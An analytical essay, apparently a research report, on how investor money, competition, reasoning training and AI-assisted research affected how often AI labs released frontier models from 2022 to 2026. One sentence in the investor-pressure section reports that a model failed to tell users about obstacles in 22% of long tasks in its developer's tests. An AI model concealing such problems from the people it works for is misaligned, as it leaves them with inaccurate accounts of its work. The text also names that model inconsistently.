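AI companies could use more chips after 2022 because investors paid for them. Competition was partly responsible for the effects of those chips if investors paid because rivals were racing, but not if they would have paid anyway. The dates of the payments and the reasons people gave for them help show which is true.

### Money before ChatGPT

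OpenAI was already spending heavily when it launched ChatGPT. According to company documents that Fortune obtained (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*), OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022 and $89 million on its staff of around 300, with revenue of less than $30 million. Investors made up the difference, chiefly Microsoft, which had announced a $1 billion investment in 2019 and later quietly invested another $2 billion.

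Rivalry also contributed to this early investment. According to Kahn, OpenAI's founders met in 2015 to plan the laboratory because they feared that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, would monopolise advanced AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was desperate to show that his company could compete in a field where people thought it was trailing.

Other investors were also funding AI companies before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic announced a $580 million round in April 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney boomed that year, and Stability AI, the company behind a free competitor, raised about $100 million in October, six weeks before ChatGPT. The largest technology companies paid for their own systems out of profits. Microsoft was building a cluster for its own language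 models before it backed OpenAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of $31.5 billion in 2022, up from $24.6 billion in 2021, though much of that was unrelated to AI.

### Money after ChatGPT

In late January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. The chatbot's success probably improved OpenAI's terms. But Kahn reports that OpenAI was already raising a large sum when it launched ChatGPT, so it would probably have received some of this money anyway.

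Investors then put money into OpenAI's rivals too. Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in it. Mistral, a French company, raised €105 million in June, within weeks of its founding. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024.

The big technology companies reacted more slowly. Alphabet's capital spending barely rose in 2023, to $32.3 billion, and Meta's fell. Alphabet's jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. By 2026 both companies wanted outside money for their data centres. Alphabet planned to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta hoped to sell up to $95 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

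Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, roughly 137 times what it raised in its 2022 round. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. All six make or rent out AI chips, so some of their investment will come back to them as sales.

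Customers now pay for much of the cost of computing. The table combines revenue figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* with computing spending from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Spending on computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
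|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | about $2.4 billion | $0.16 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

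The figures slightly overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. As Inside Retail explains, Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through partners such as Amazon and Google, including the partners' share, whereas OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft.

OpenAI still depends on investors. *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (Xia, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's quarterly revenue first passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

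### How money shortens the cycle, and how long it takes

Money pays for chips and for the researchers who design the experiments, and it protects a company against failed training runs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that a run may take weeks or months. A company that can afford only one run loses that time if the run fails. A richer company can start a second run with a different design before it knows whether the first will succeed.

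Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes towards future models. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion.

Money can also shorten the pooled gap by creating new companies, as it did with Mistral and xAI.

These effects take time because chips must be installed before a company can use them. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of its newest contracts extend much further.

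| Supplier | Value of the contract | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | all of it expected by December 2026 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | spending starts in November 2026 |
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | some in 2026, more from 2027 |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | first chips in 2027 |
| Google and other suppliers of TPUs | an estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |

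The SpaceXAI contracts are the exception. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* dates them to between May and October 2026, so the last of the capacity should arrive two to seven months after signing. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, can presumably deliver this quickly because it already has many of the chips. A company with enough money can therefore avoid the wait by taking capacity that a rival could have used.

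Computing power costs more when a company needs it quickly. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of what it spent on all computing in the previous six months. Rijo quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic buys it when customer demand exceeds its supply, so the spending probably did more to serve customers than to speed up the next model, though it may have let Anthropic keep some chips on research.

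Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary because they cover different contracts. The Korea Times and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* both take a figure of $518 billion from the same September Reuters report. The Korea Times gives it for the "coming year", while IBTimes UK spreads it over a decade, which is far more plausible. The newest total is $900.9 billion, in a filing of 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

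A funding round can help a company long before it spends the money. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its models up to that point had therefore used less than $10 billion of investors' money on balance, and customers had paid the rest of their cost. The unspent money presumably reassured suppliers, who were signing contracts worth many times Anthropic's annual revenue. The IPO added to this money too late to speed up any of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

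### Whether the releases of 2023 came too soon

If turning money into a working cluster takes 12 to 18 months, the money Microsoft promised in January 2023 would have produced one between January and July 2024. Pretraining and post-training would add about five months, so a model trained on that cluster would have been released between June and December 2024. By this estimate, the training of frontier models released in 2023 did not depend on money raised after ChatGPT's launch.

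Individual cases fit this account. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, and Kahn describes the model as already in testing in January 2023, the month of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in early 2022. Google paid for Bard and Gemini from its own profits.

The lag isn't a strict minimum, because a company that expects money can spend what it already has sooner. OpenAI may have moved chips or staff to GPT-4 in early 2023 knowing that Microsoft would replace them. It also now needed computing for ChatGPT, which Altman said cost "single-digit cents" per conversation. The new money probably made it easier to offer GPT-4 to the public in March.

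Small models take much less time to develop. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, three months after its first funding round, but the model had only 7 billion parameters and was far behind the frontier. xAI announced its first Grok model that November, four months after Elon Musk unveiled the company. New investment could therefore bring in new developers within a year.

The jump in record-setting models in 2024 came at roughly the time money raised after ChatGPT could be expected to have an effect, but the chip shortage also ended and the first reasoning models appeared around then.

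### Which money belongs to the race

If competition attracted the investment, comparing companies with equal funding will miss the effect competition had through funding. Suppose two companies have $10 billion each, and one has three close rivals while the other has none. If both release models at the same pace, competition seems to have no effect. But the first company may have its $10 billion only because its three rivals alarmed investors. Money from cloud profits or from a general belief that larger models would pay off is instead a common cause of competition and faster releases, and leaving it out of the analysis gives competition too much credit.

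Anthropic's early funding is an example of a common cause of competition and model releases. The 2022 round kept the company working on Claude, and a rumour about that work prompted Altman to hurry ChatGPT out. The money also helped to pay for Anthropic's own models. Because the round came before ChatGPT, a race that began with ChatGPT cannot have caused it.

The other flows are less tidy.

| Money | Likely reason for it | Role in the race after ChatGPT |
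|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first $3 billion for OpenAI | Microsoft was behind in AI, and OpenAI needed a supercomputer | Common cause |
| Anthropic's 2022 round and the image-generator rounds | Belief in the technology | Common cause, though the image companies added little to language models |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, January 2023 | Talks already under way, then ChatGPT's success | Partly a channel |
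| Mistral's and xAI's first rounds | Demand for alternatives to OpenAI | Mostly a channel |
| Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic | They sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with Microsoft | Mostly a channel |
| Customer revenue, 2025 and 2026 | People found the models useful | An effect of earlier releases |

How to classify the first row depends on which competition is meant. Microsoft was already competing with other companies, mainly Google, before ChatGPT, and its early investment was one way it did so. Part of that money therefore counts as an effect of competition in general, but not as an effect of ChatGPT.

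Big technology companies' profits also made investment possible but did not cause it. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was about 15% of Microsoft's pre-tax profits for a single year, by Kahn's figures, so the company could have invested that much well before 2023. By then it wanted to invest more. ChatGPT's success and the prospect of taking search customers from Google both plausibly contributed to this, but so did OpenAI's better technology. The safety researcher Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, have each estimated how much investment ChatGPT itself brought in.

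At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that buying too little computing capacity could send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, according to EconoTimes. He said the company plans for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects to do better about nine times in ten. His remarks are direct evidence that competition affects chip orders, but we can't tell from them how many fewer chips Anthropic would have bought without rivals, since even a company with no competitors would lose sales if it ran out of capacity.

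### Why credit depends on the order of removal

Even someone who knew the source of every dollar would have trouble dividing the credit. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Situation | Gap between releases |
|---|---|
| Neither competition nor extra money | 12 months |
| Competition alone | 9 months |
| Extra money alone | 8 months |
| Both | 4 months |

Competition and money together shorten the gap by 8 months, from 12 to 4. If we remove competition first, the gap rises from 4 months to 8, so we attribute 4 months to competition and the other 4 to money. If we remove money first, the gap rises from 4 months to 9, so we attribute 5 months to money and the other 3 to competition.

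Both calculations are correct. Competition alone saves three months and money alone saves four, for a total of seven, so the eighth month is saved only when both causes are present. Each calculation credits that month to the cause it removes first. The average of the two results, which economists call the Shapley value, is 3.5 months for competition and 4.5 for money.

Competition's share also depends on the unit. The same gaps amount to 1, 1⅓, 1½ and 3 releases a year. Measured in extra releases, competition's share is 75% if we remove it first and 17% if we remove it second. The average, 46%, is close to the 44% we get by counting months, but quoting only one order can make competition look either dominant or trivial.

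Gan runs into this problem when he asks how much of the difference between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from companies ignoring the danger they create for one another. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe. The average over both orders is 65%, so removing it second must close less than 40%. If he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%.

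The invented example also assumes that the money would have been invested without competition. If competition attracted all of it, removing competition would also remove the money, the gap would return to 12 months, and competition would account for the whole eight-month reduction. If competition attracted half of it, and the other half alone would give a gap of ten months, competition would account for six months of the reduction. The order of removal changes competition's share by one month in this example, while the amount of money that competition attracted can change it by four or five. A better estimate of that amount would therefore be more useful than a better way to divide the credit.

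### Pressure from investors to release

The influence also runs the other way, because companies that need money have reasons to show investors something new. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the timing of ChatGPT's launch with the fundraising then under way, but OpenAI said this was a coincidence. Its executives also seem to have expected little from the launch, which makes it less likely that they meant it to impress investors.

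In 2026 the two leading companies competed directly over their stock market listings. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Inside Retail, executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. The same report describes the rivalry between Altman and Amodei as influencing how quickly AI tools come out, but gives no example of either company hurrying a model for the sake of a listing. OpenAI later dropped its plan to list in 2026.

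A Reuters story in the Korea Times reports that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September to counter OpenAI's momentum ahead of the IPO. No source in the story confirms this motive, and the IPO was still two months away. The need to respond to a rival's strong model would be enough to explain the release.

Xia argues more broadly that launches have become a performance target and that companies now release models to improve their accounts. Xia's main example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI advertised the model's low cost per task, and Xia suggests that the company wanted investors to believe its losses would shrink. Xia also argues that OpenAI launched the model despite known faults. In OpenAI's own tests, the model failed to tell the user about an obstacle in 22% of the long tasks where it met one, twice the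 rate of the previous version.

The timing suggests that OpenAI may have released GPT-6.1 Astra to spoil Anthropic's share sale, but it had shelved the model in October, when a launch would have upstaged Anthropic's preparations just as well. The launch did not spoil the sale, as Anthropic priced its shares the next day at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Xia presents the financial motive as a guess, and the article wrongly puts Anthropic's value after the first day at $1.27 trillion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives about $1.75 trillion.

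Shareholders will have little formal power to demand launches from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Amodei promised in a statement after the listing to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

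Anthropic's computing contracts may put more pressure on it to release models quickly than its shareholders do. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due within 12 months, and it has to pay staff and partners too. It therefore needs sales to keep growing. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Part of that share comes from customers switching to each new version. If no new version appeared, they would keep using the old one for a while, at least until a rival released a better model.

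## Reasoning training and the several releases it draws from one base model

Pretraining a frontier model can take months, so a company that wants to sell a better one every few weeks can't start from scratch each time. Since late 2024, continuing to train an existing model has been a good alternative.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model, usually one already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The developer collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming exercises with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, which differ because it picks each next piece of text partly at random. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The developer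 then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

In the simplest version, each attempt gets a weight

*w* = *r* − *r̄*

where *r* is the attempt's mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and *r̄* is the average mark of all the attempts at that task. The update makes an attempt more probable in proportion to its weight, or less probable if the weight is negative. If the model gets 4 out of 16 attempts right, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If it gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, every weight is zero and it learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

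The base model matters because it must already succeed at a problem occasionally, though nobody has to show it how. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar point in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. He adds that the method works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Training on human ratings can handle vaguer tasks but is harder to scale.

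The rounds have to happen in order, so a long run still takes weeks. But the model improves along the way, and the company can release a copy mid-run and keep training, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3 and 3.1. A model taken halfway through pretraining is much less useful to customers.

### Bases that companies used more than once

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The dates and ECI scores below are from Epoch AI.

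| Model | Released | Days since the model above | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | | 135.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 150.0 |

OpenAI describes o3-pro as a version of o3 that reasons for longer, so the two share a base model. It has published little about which base models the others were built on. Outsiders who try to infer this from each model's knowledge disagree even about whether GPT-5 had a new base.

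The first gaps in the table aren't short. OpenAI had taken only 34 days to get from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, before it had a reasoning model. Starting in September, the improvements became larger: o1-preview and o1 each gained almost seven points on OpenAI's previous best. So at OpenAI, reasoning training brought bigger improvements before it brought more frequent ones.

Other companies provide better evidence that a base model can be reused, because they have published more. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days after V3, the model R1 started from, and also published its method. A related model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning without first seeing worked solutions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* reports that the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly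 more important than R1. If models don't need worked solutions, developers can repeat the process with little more than chips and problems whose answers can be checked.

R1's extra training was small next to V3's. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ including V3's training, so the reasoning stage added about 18%. Dollar figures are less reliable. DeepSeek's $5.58 million figure was for a foundation model, and according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called it misleading because it left out research, experiments and data.

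Two other companies followed the same route more slowly.

| Base | Reasoning model | Time between releases | Gain in ECI score | Extra training, as a share of the base (Epoch AI's estimate or assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | 25 days | 6.6 points | 18% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | K2 Thinking | about four months | 5.5 points | 1% to 100% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Grok 4 | nearly five months | 7.8 points | 10% to 100% |

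The wide ranges show how little outsiders know about these costs. Even Grok 4's reuse of Grok 3's pretraining is inferred from a slide that xAI showed at the launch. The gains are better established, and each equals about a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning training.

DeepSeek kept building on V3, releasing seven models on that base between 26 December 2024 and 1 December 2025, counting updates and one experimental version. It released one every 57 days on average, and the score rose by 13 points. Not all of the gain came from reasoning training, because DeepSeek made other changes too. Pretraining V3 took only about 55 days, so in principle the company could have pretrained a new base for nearly every release. By reusing V3, it avoided tying up chips in pretraining, spending months on preparatory experiments and risking a failed run.

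### Amodei's "crossover point"

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published nine days after R1, is the best-known explanation of why these gains came so fast. Amodei thought R1 less interesting than V3 because it "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1, but he was interested in how little the replication had cost. He wrote that all the companies were still spending very little on the reasoning stage, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Pretraining a mid-sized model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so companies could increase spending on the reasoning stage many times over before it added much to the total cost.

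Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, but he expected that to "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that three to five companies in the United States and one in China were near the frontier, and that the Chinese company's future depended on getting far more chips. He had an interest in saying so, because the essay argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China and DeepSeek competes with Anthropic.

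The prediction has held up only in part. R1 was three points behind o1 on the ECI when it came out. In July 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was five points behind Claude Fable 5. At the recent rate of progress, the lag grew from about two and a half months to a little over four, but each score is uncertain by a few points, so the change could be noise. Meanwhile, more companies have become capable of building strong models. By August 2026 Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and xAI all had models that outscored GPT-5, the best model in the world a year earlier. A method that many companies could copy cheaply would have shortened the pooled gap between releases even if no single company had sped up.

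### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI has measured the acceleration in three ways. The figures already mentioned, 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and six for others, are the slopes of two straight lines. One line is fitted to 13 reasoning models and the other to ten non-reasoning models, each of which beat every earlier model of its kind. The reasoning line also starts higher. In September 2024 it was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

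This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line stops there. Later gains from other causes, including larger clusters and bigger budgets, are therefore counted as gains from reasoning training.

GPT-4's long lead in 2023 also lowers the average of six points a year. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. That figure somewhat overstates the trend, because Opus sits below the fitted line and GPT-4.5 above it. Even so, ordinary models were improving much faster in 2024 than in 2023, and a good part of the difference between six and 14 existed before reasoning training could have caused it.

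Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful analysis that fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to each of four measures of capability. It then tested how well each curve, fitted only to earlier models, predicted the scores of later ones. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

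A company that releases more often will seem to improve faster if each release counts as one data point. As a robustness check, Epoch AI therefore also ran the analysis on daily values, filling in the days between releases. The main conclusions held, as they did when it changed which models to include. Epoch AI also dropped individual data points, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see which curves ranked first only by chance.

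The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a skill that companies have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reasoning training should help most in those subjects, so the pattern fits the explanation. Acceleration may therefore have been smaller in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice.

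Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months of one another. Companies used more reinforcement learning, models wrote longer chains of reasoning, and companies used more computing power to answer each question. Using more computing power per question can raise a score without further training, as o3-pro shows.

### Whether the speed-up began too early

The third analysis seems to contradict the other two. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set records, and fitted a line with a single bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and the best fit was 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The bent line fitted better than a straight one in about 80% or 90% of 2,000 random resamplings of the data, depending on the statistical criterion.

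The acceleration is estimated to have begun in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. The 90% interval for that date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends 24 days before the release. On its face, this is strong evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

But the method requires the two halves of the line to meet. If scores had risen slowly until September 2024, then jumped by several points and climbed faster, the line would have to bend before September to reach the new level in time. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show how large this effect is, because the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. The analysis would therefore produce a bend at about the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September, so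 the April date barely helps to decide between the explanations.

A second series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It tracks the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in this series in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. But o1-preview managed tasks of only 22 minutes, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, managed 30. Reasoning models took a clear lead only with o1 (39 minutes) in December and o3 (91 minutes) the following April.

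Release dates are a bigger problem for the explanation than the bend is. Between 29 February and 20 June 2024, four models set successive records on the ECI, 40, 34 and 38 days apart, and none was a reasoning model. Gaps that short are also typical of 2025 and 2026. The pooled gap fell between 2023 and 2024 by every count that covers both years, when very few releases were reasoning models.

Companies use models internally before they release them, so OpenAI may have had a working reasoning model months before September and could have used it to write training data for an ordinary one. That might account for GPT-4o. It doesn't account for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set two of those records, because Anthropic moved its researchers to reasoning models only around late 2024, according to Reuters' sources. Amodei also wrote that no larger or more expensive model was used to train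 3.5 Sonnet. The chips and money that reached companies in 2024 fit the dates of these models much better than reasoning training does.

### When reasoning training costs as much as pretraining

Amodei's argument implies that the quick gains should run out. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and each tenfold increase in reasoning training brings a similar improvement.

| Reasoning training | Total cost | Increase in the total |
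|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase takes very little extra computing power, and the second takes an amount a company can still spare. After that, a company can manage another only as fast as it gets more chips. Even at the rate OpenAI's capacity grew in 2025, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

Epoch AI puts o3's reasoning training at about a tenth of the cost of pretraining, which places it in the second row of the table. Grok 4 may already have been in the third row by July 2025, which could help explain why it took so long to follow Grok 3. The Decoder mentions research suggesting that reasoning training adds no new abilities and only teaches a model to use its existing ones more efficiently. If that is right, each base model also limits how far reasoning training can go, and a company needs a better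 base to go further.

The gains haven't faded so far: Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is straight from September 2024 to June 2026. But pretraining had begun to improve again by the end of that period, so it is unclear from the line whether reasoning training was still producing the gains.

### OpenAI's pretraining curve

The evidence for this comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, a date given by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the company published the internal measure it uses to track pretraining. Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to agree on limits to development based partly on this measure.

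The measure is called log-perplexity. OpenAI takes text that the model did not train on, and at each point checks what probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces and each *p* is one of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right piece.

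In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the points off the chart and finds little difference in prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, but substantial improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 scored 27 points more than GPT-4. If OpenAI's base models were hardly better at prediction, most of that gain must have come from post-training, including reasoning training. This is the strongest evidence for the reasoning explanation, at least for OpenAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

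The curve has weaknesses. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the curve could miss progress on other subjects. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to guess, so a better model could get the same score as its predecessor. thezvi doubts that this explains the shape but doesn't rule it out. A flat curve can also hide savings. A base model that predicts as well as GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost is progress, and cheaper base models make experiments and reasoning runs faster.

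Comparisons between companies are even harder, but one is possible. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, split the same way, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex only 56 days after GPT-5.2, even though the newer model seems to have had a better base. A company doesn't need to reuse a base to release models quickly if it can pretrain the next base while still selling models built on the last one. So reuse probably matters most to companies with few chips, such as DeepSeek, and mattered more to OpenAI in 2025 than it does now.

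### Whether the method owes anything to competition

Pachocki writes that GPT-4 was good at working through problems in steps, which motivated OpenAI to train that ability deliberately. GPT-4's pretraining predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI did not need ChatGPT's success to arrive at reasoning training.

Rivalry had more to do with how the method spread. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that R1 came out four months after o1, counting from o1's preview. Epoch AI's table lists a Google reasoning model a day after R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February 2025. Reuters' sources say OpenAI's early success prompted Amodei to redirect researchers at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the model Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it took only about a quarter more computation to train than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

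Amodei may have feared losing customers, or he may simply have learned that the method worked. Even a company with no fear of its rivals would copy a cheap way to improve its models. Either way, Anthropic's reasoning models came out sooner because a rival had gone first, so competition deserves some of the credit for them. A race accounts for a smaller part, because only the fear of losing customers counts as racing.

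Competition also affects how many models a company releases from one training run. Reasoning training produces a usable model at many points, and the company decides which of them to sell. Without rivals, it might wait for the last one. Competition gives it a reason to release sooner, but it would have much less to release without reasoning training. Some of the extra releases of 2025 therefore needed both competition and reasoning training.

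## AI systems that help build their successors

A company can use its unreleased models to help build the next one, an advantage that rivals cannot copy the way they can copy a training method. If this help speeds up research and engineering, the companies with the best models should release new ones faster and faster, while the rest keep their old pace.

Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on X in June that releases should speed up if AI can improve itself "even in a very limited way", and that this seemed to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. "Improve itself" is shorthand for a company's staff using the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor. The released model doesn't change its own parameters.

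### Counting releases at five companies

A day after Mollick's post, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested his claim on the releases of five companies from the start of 2023 to June 2026. The analysis counts new flagship models and major version changes but not minor updates. For each quarter, SwiftAlerts added up a company's releases over the latest four quarters and checked whether the total was rising, rather than fitting a curve to the data.

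| Company | Releases since the start of 2023 | Of these, in the last four quarters | SwiftAlerts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Speeding up |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | Speeding up |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat until a burst in spring 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | Declining |

These release counts are too small to sort companies into two groups. OpenAI, which is supposed to be speeding up, and Google, which isn't, differ by only one release. In the earlier part of the period, OpenAI averaged about 2.4 releases a year, and Google averaged about 2.3 from its first Gemini model onwards. Even Anthropic's increase could be due to chance. If its 13 releases had fallen at random over the 14 quarters, six or more would have landed in the last four about 14% of the time.

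The results also depend heavily on the counting rule. SwiftAlerts counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major versions but gives DeepSeek only five releases in three and a half years, although DeepSeek made seven on its V3 base alone in less than a year. Its count of zero for Meta omits Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts far more models. Over 180 days ending in autumn 2026, it has 32 from OpenAI, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic, which makes Google faster than Anthropic.

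Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn. Its models may have become good enough to help by then, which would fit the hypothesis. But if any company that speeds up is assumed to have good enough models, no release record could count against the hypothesis.

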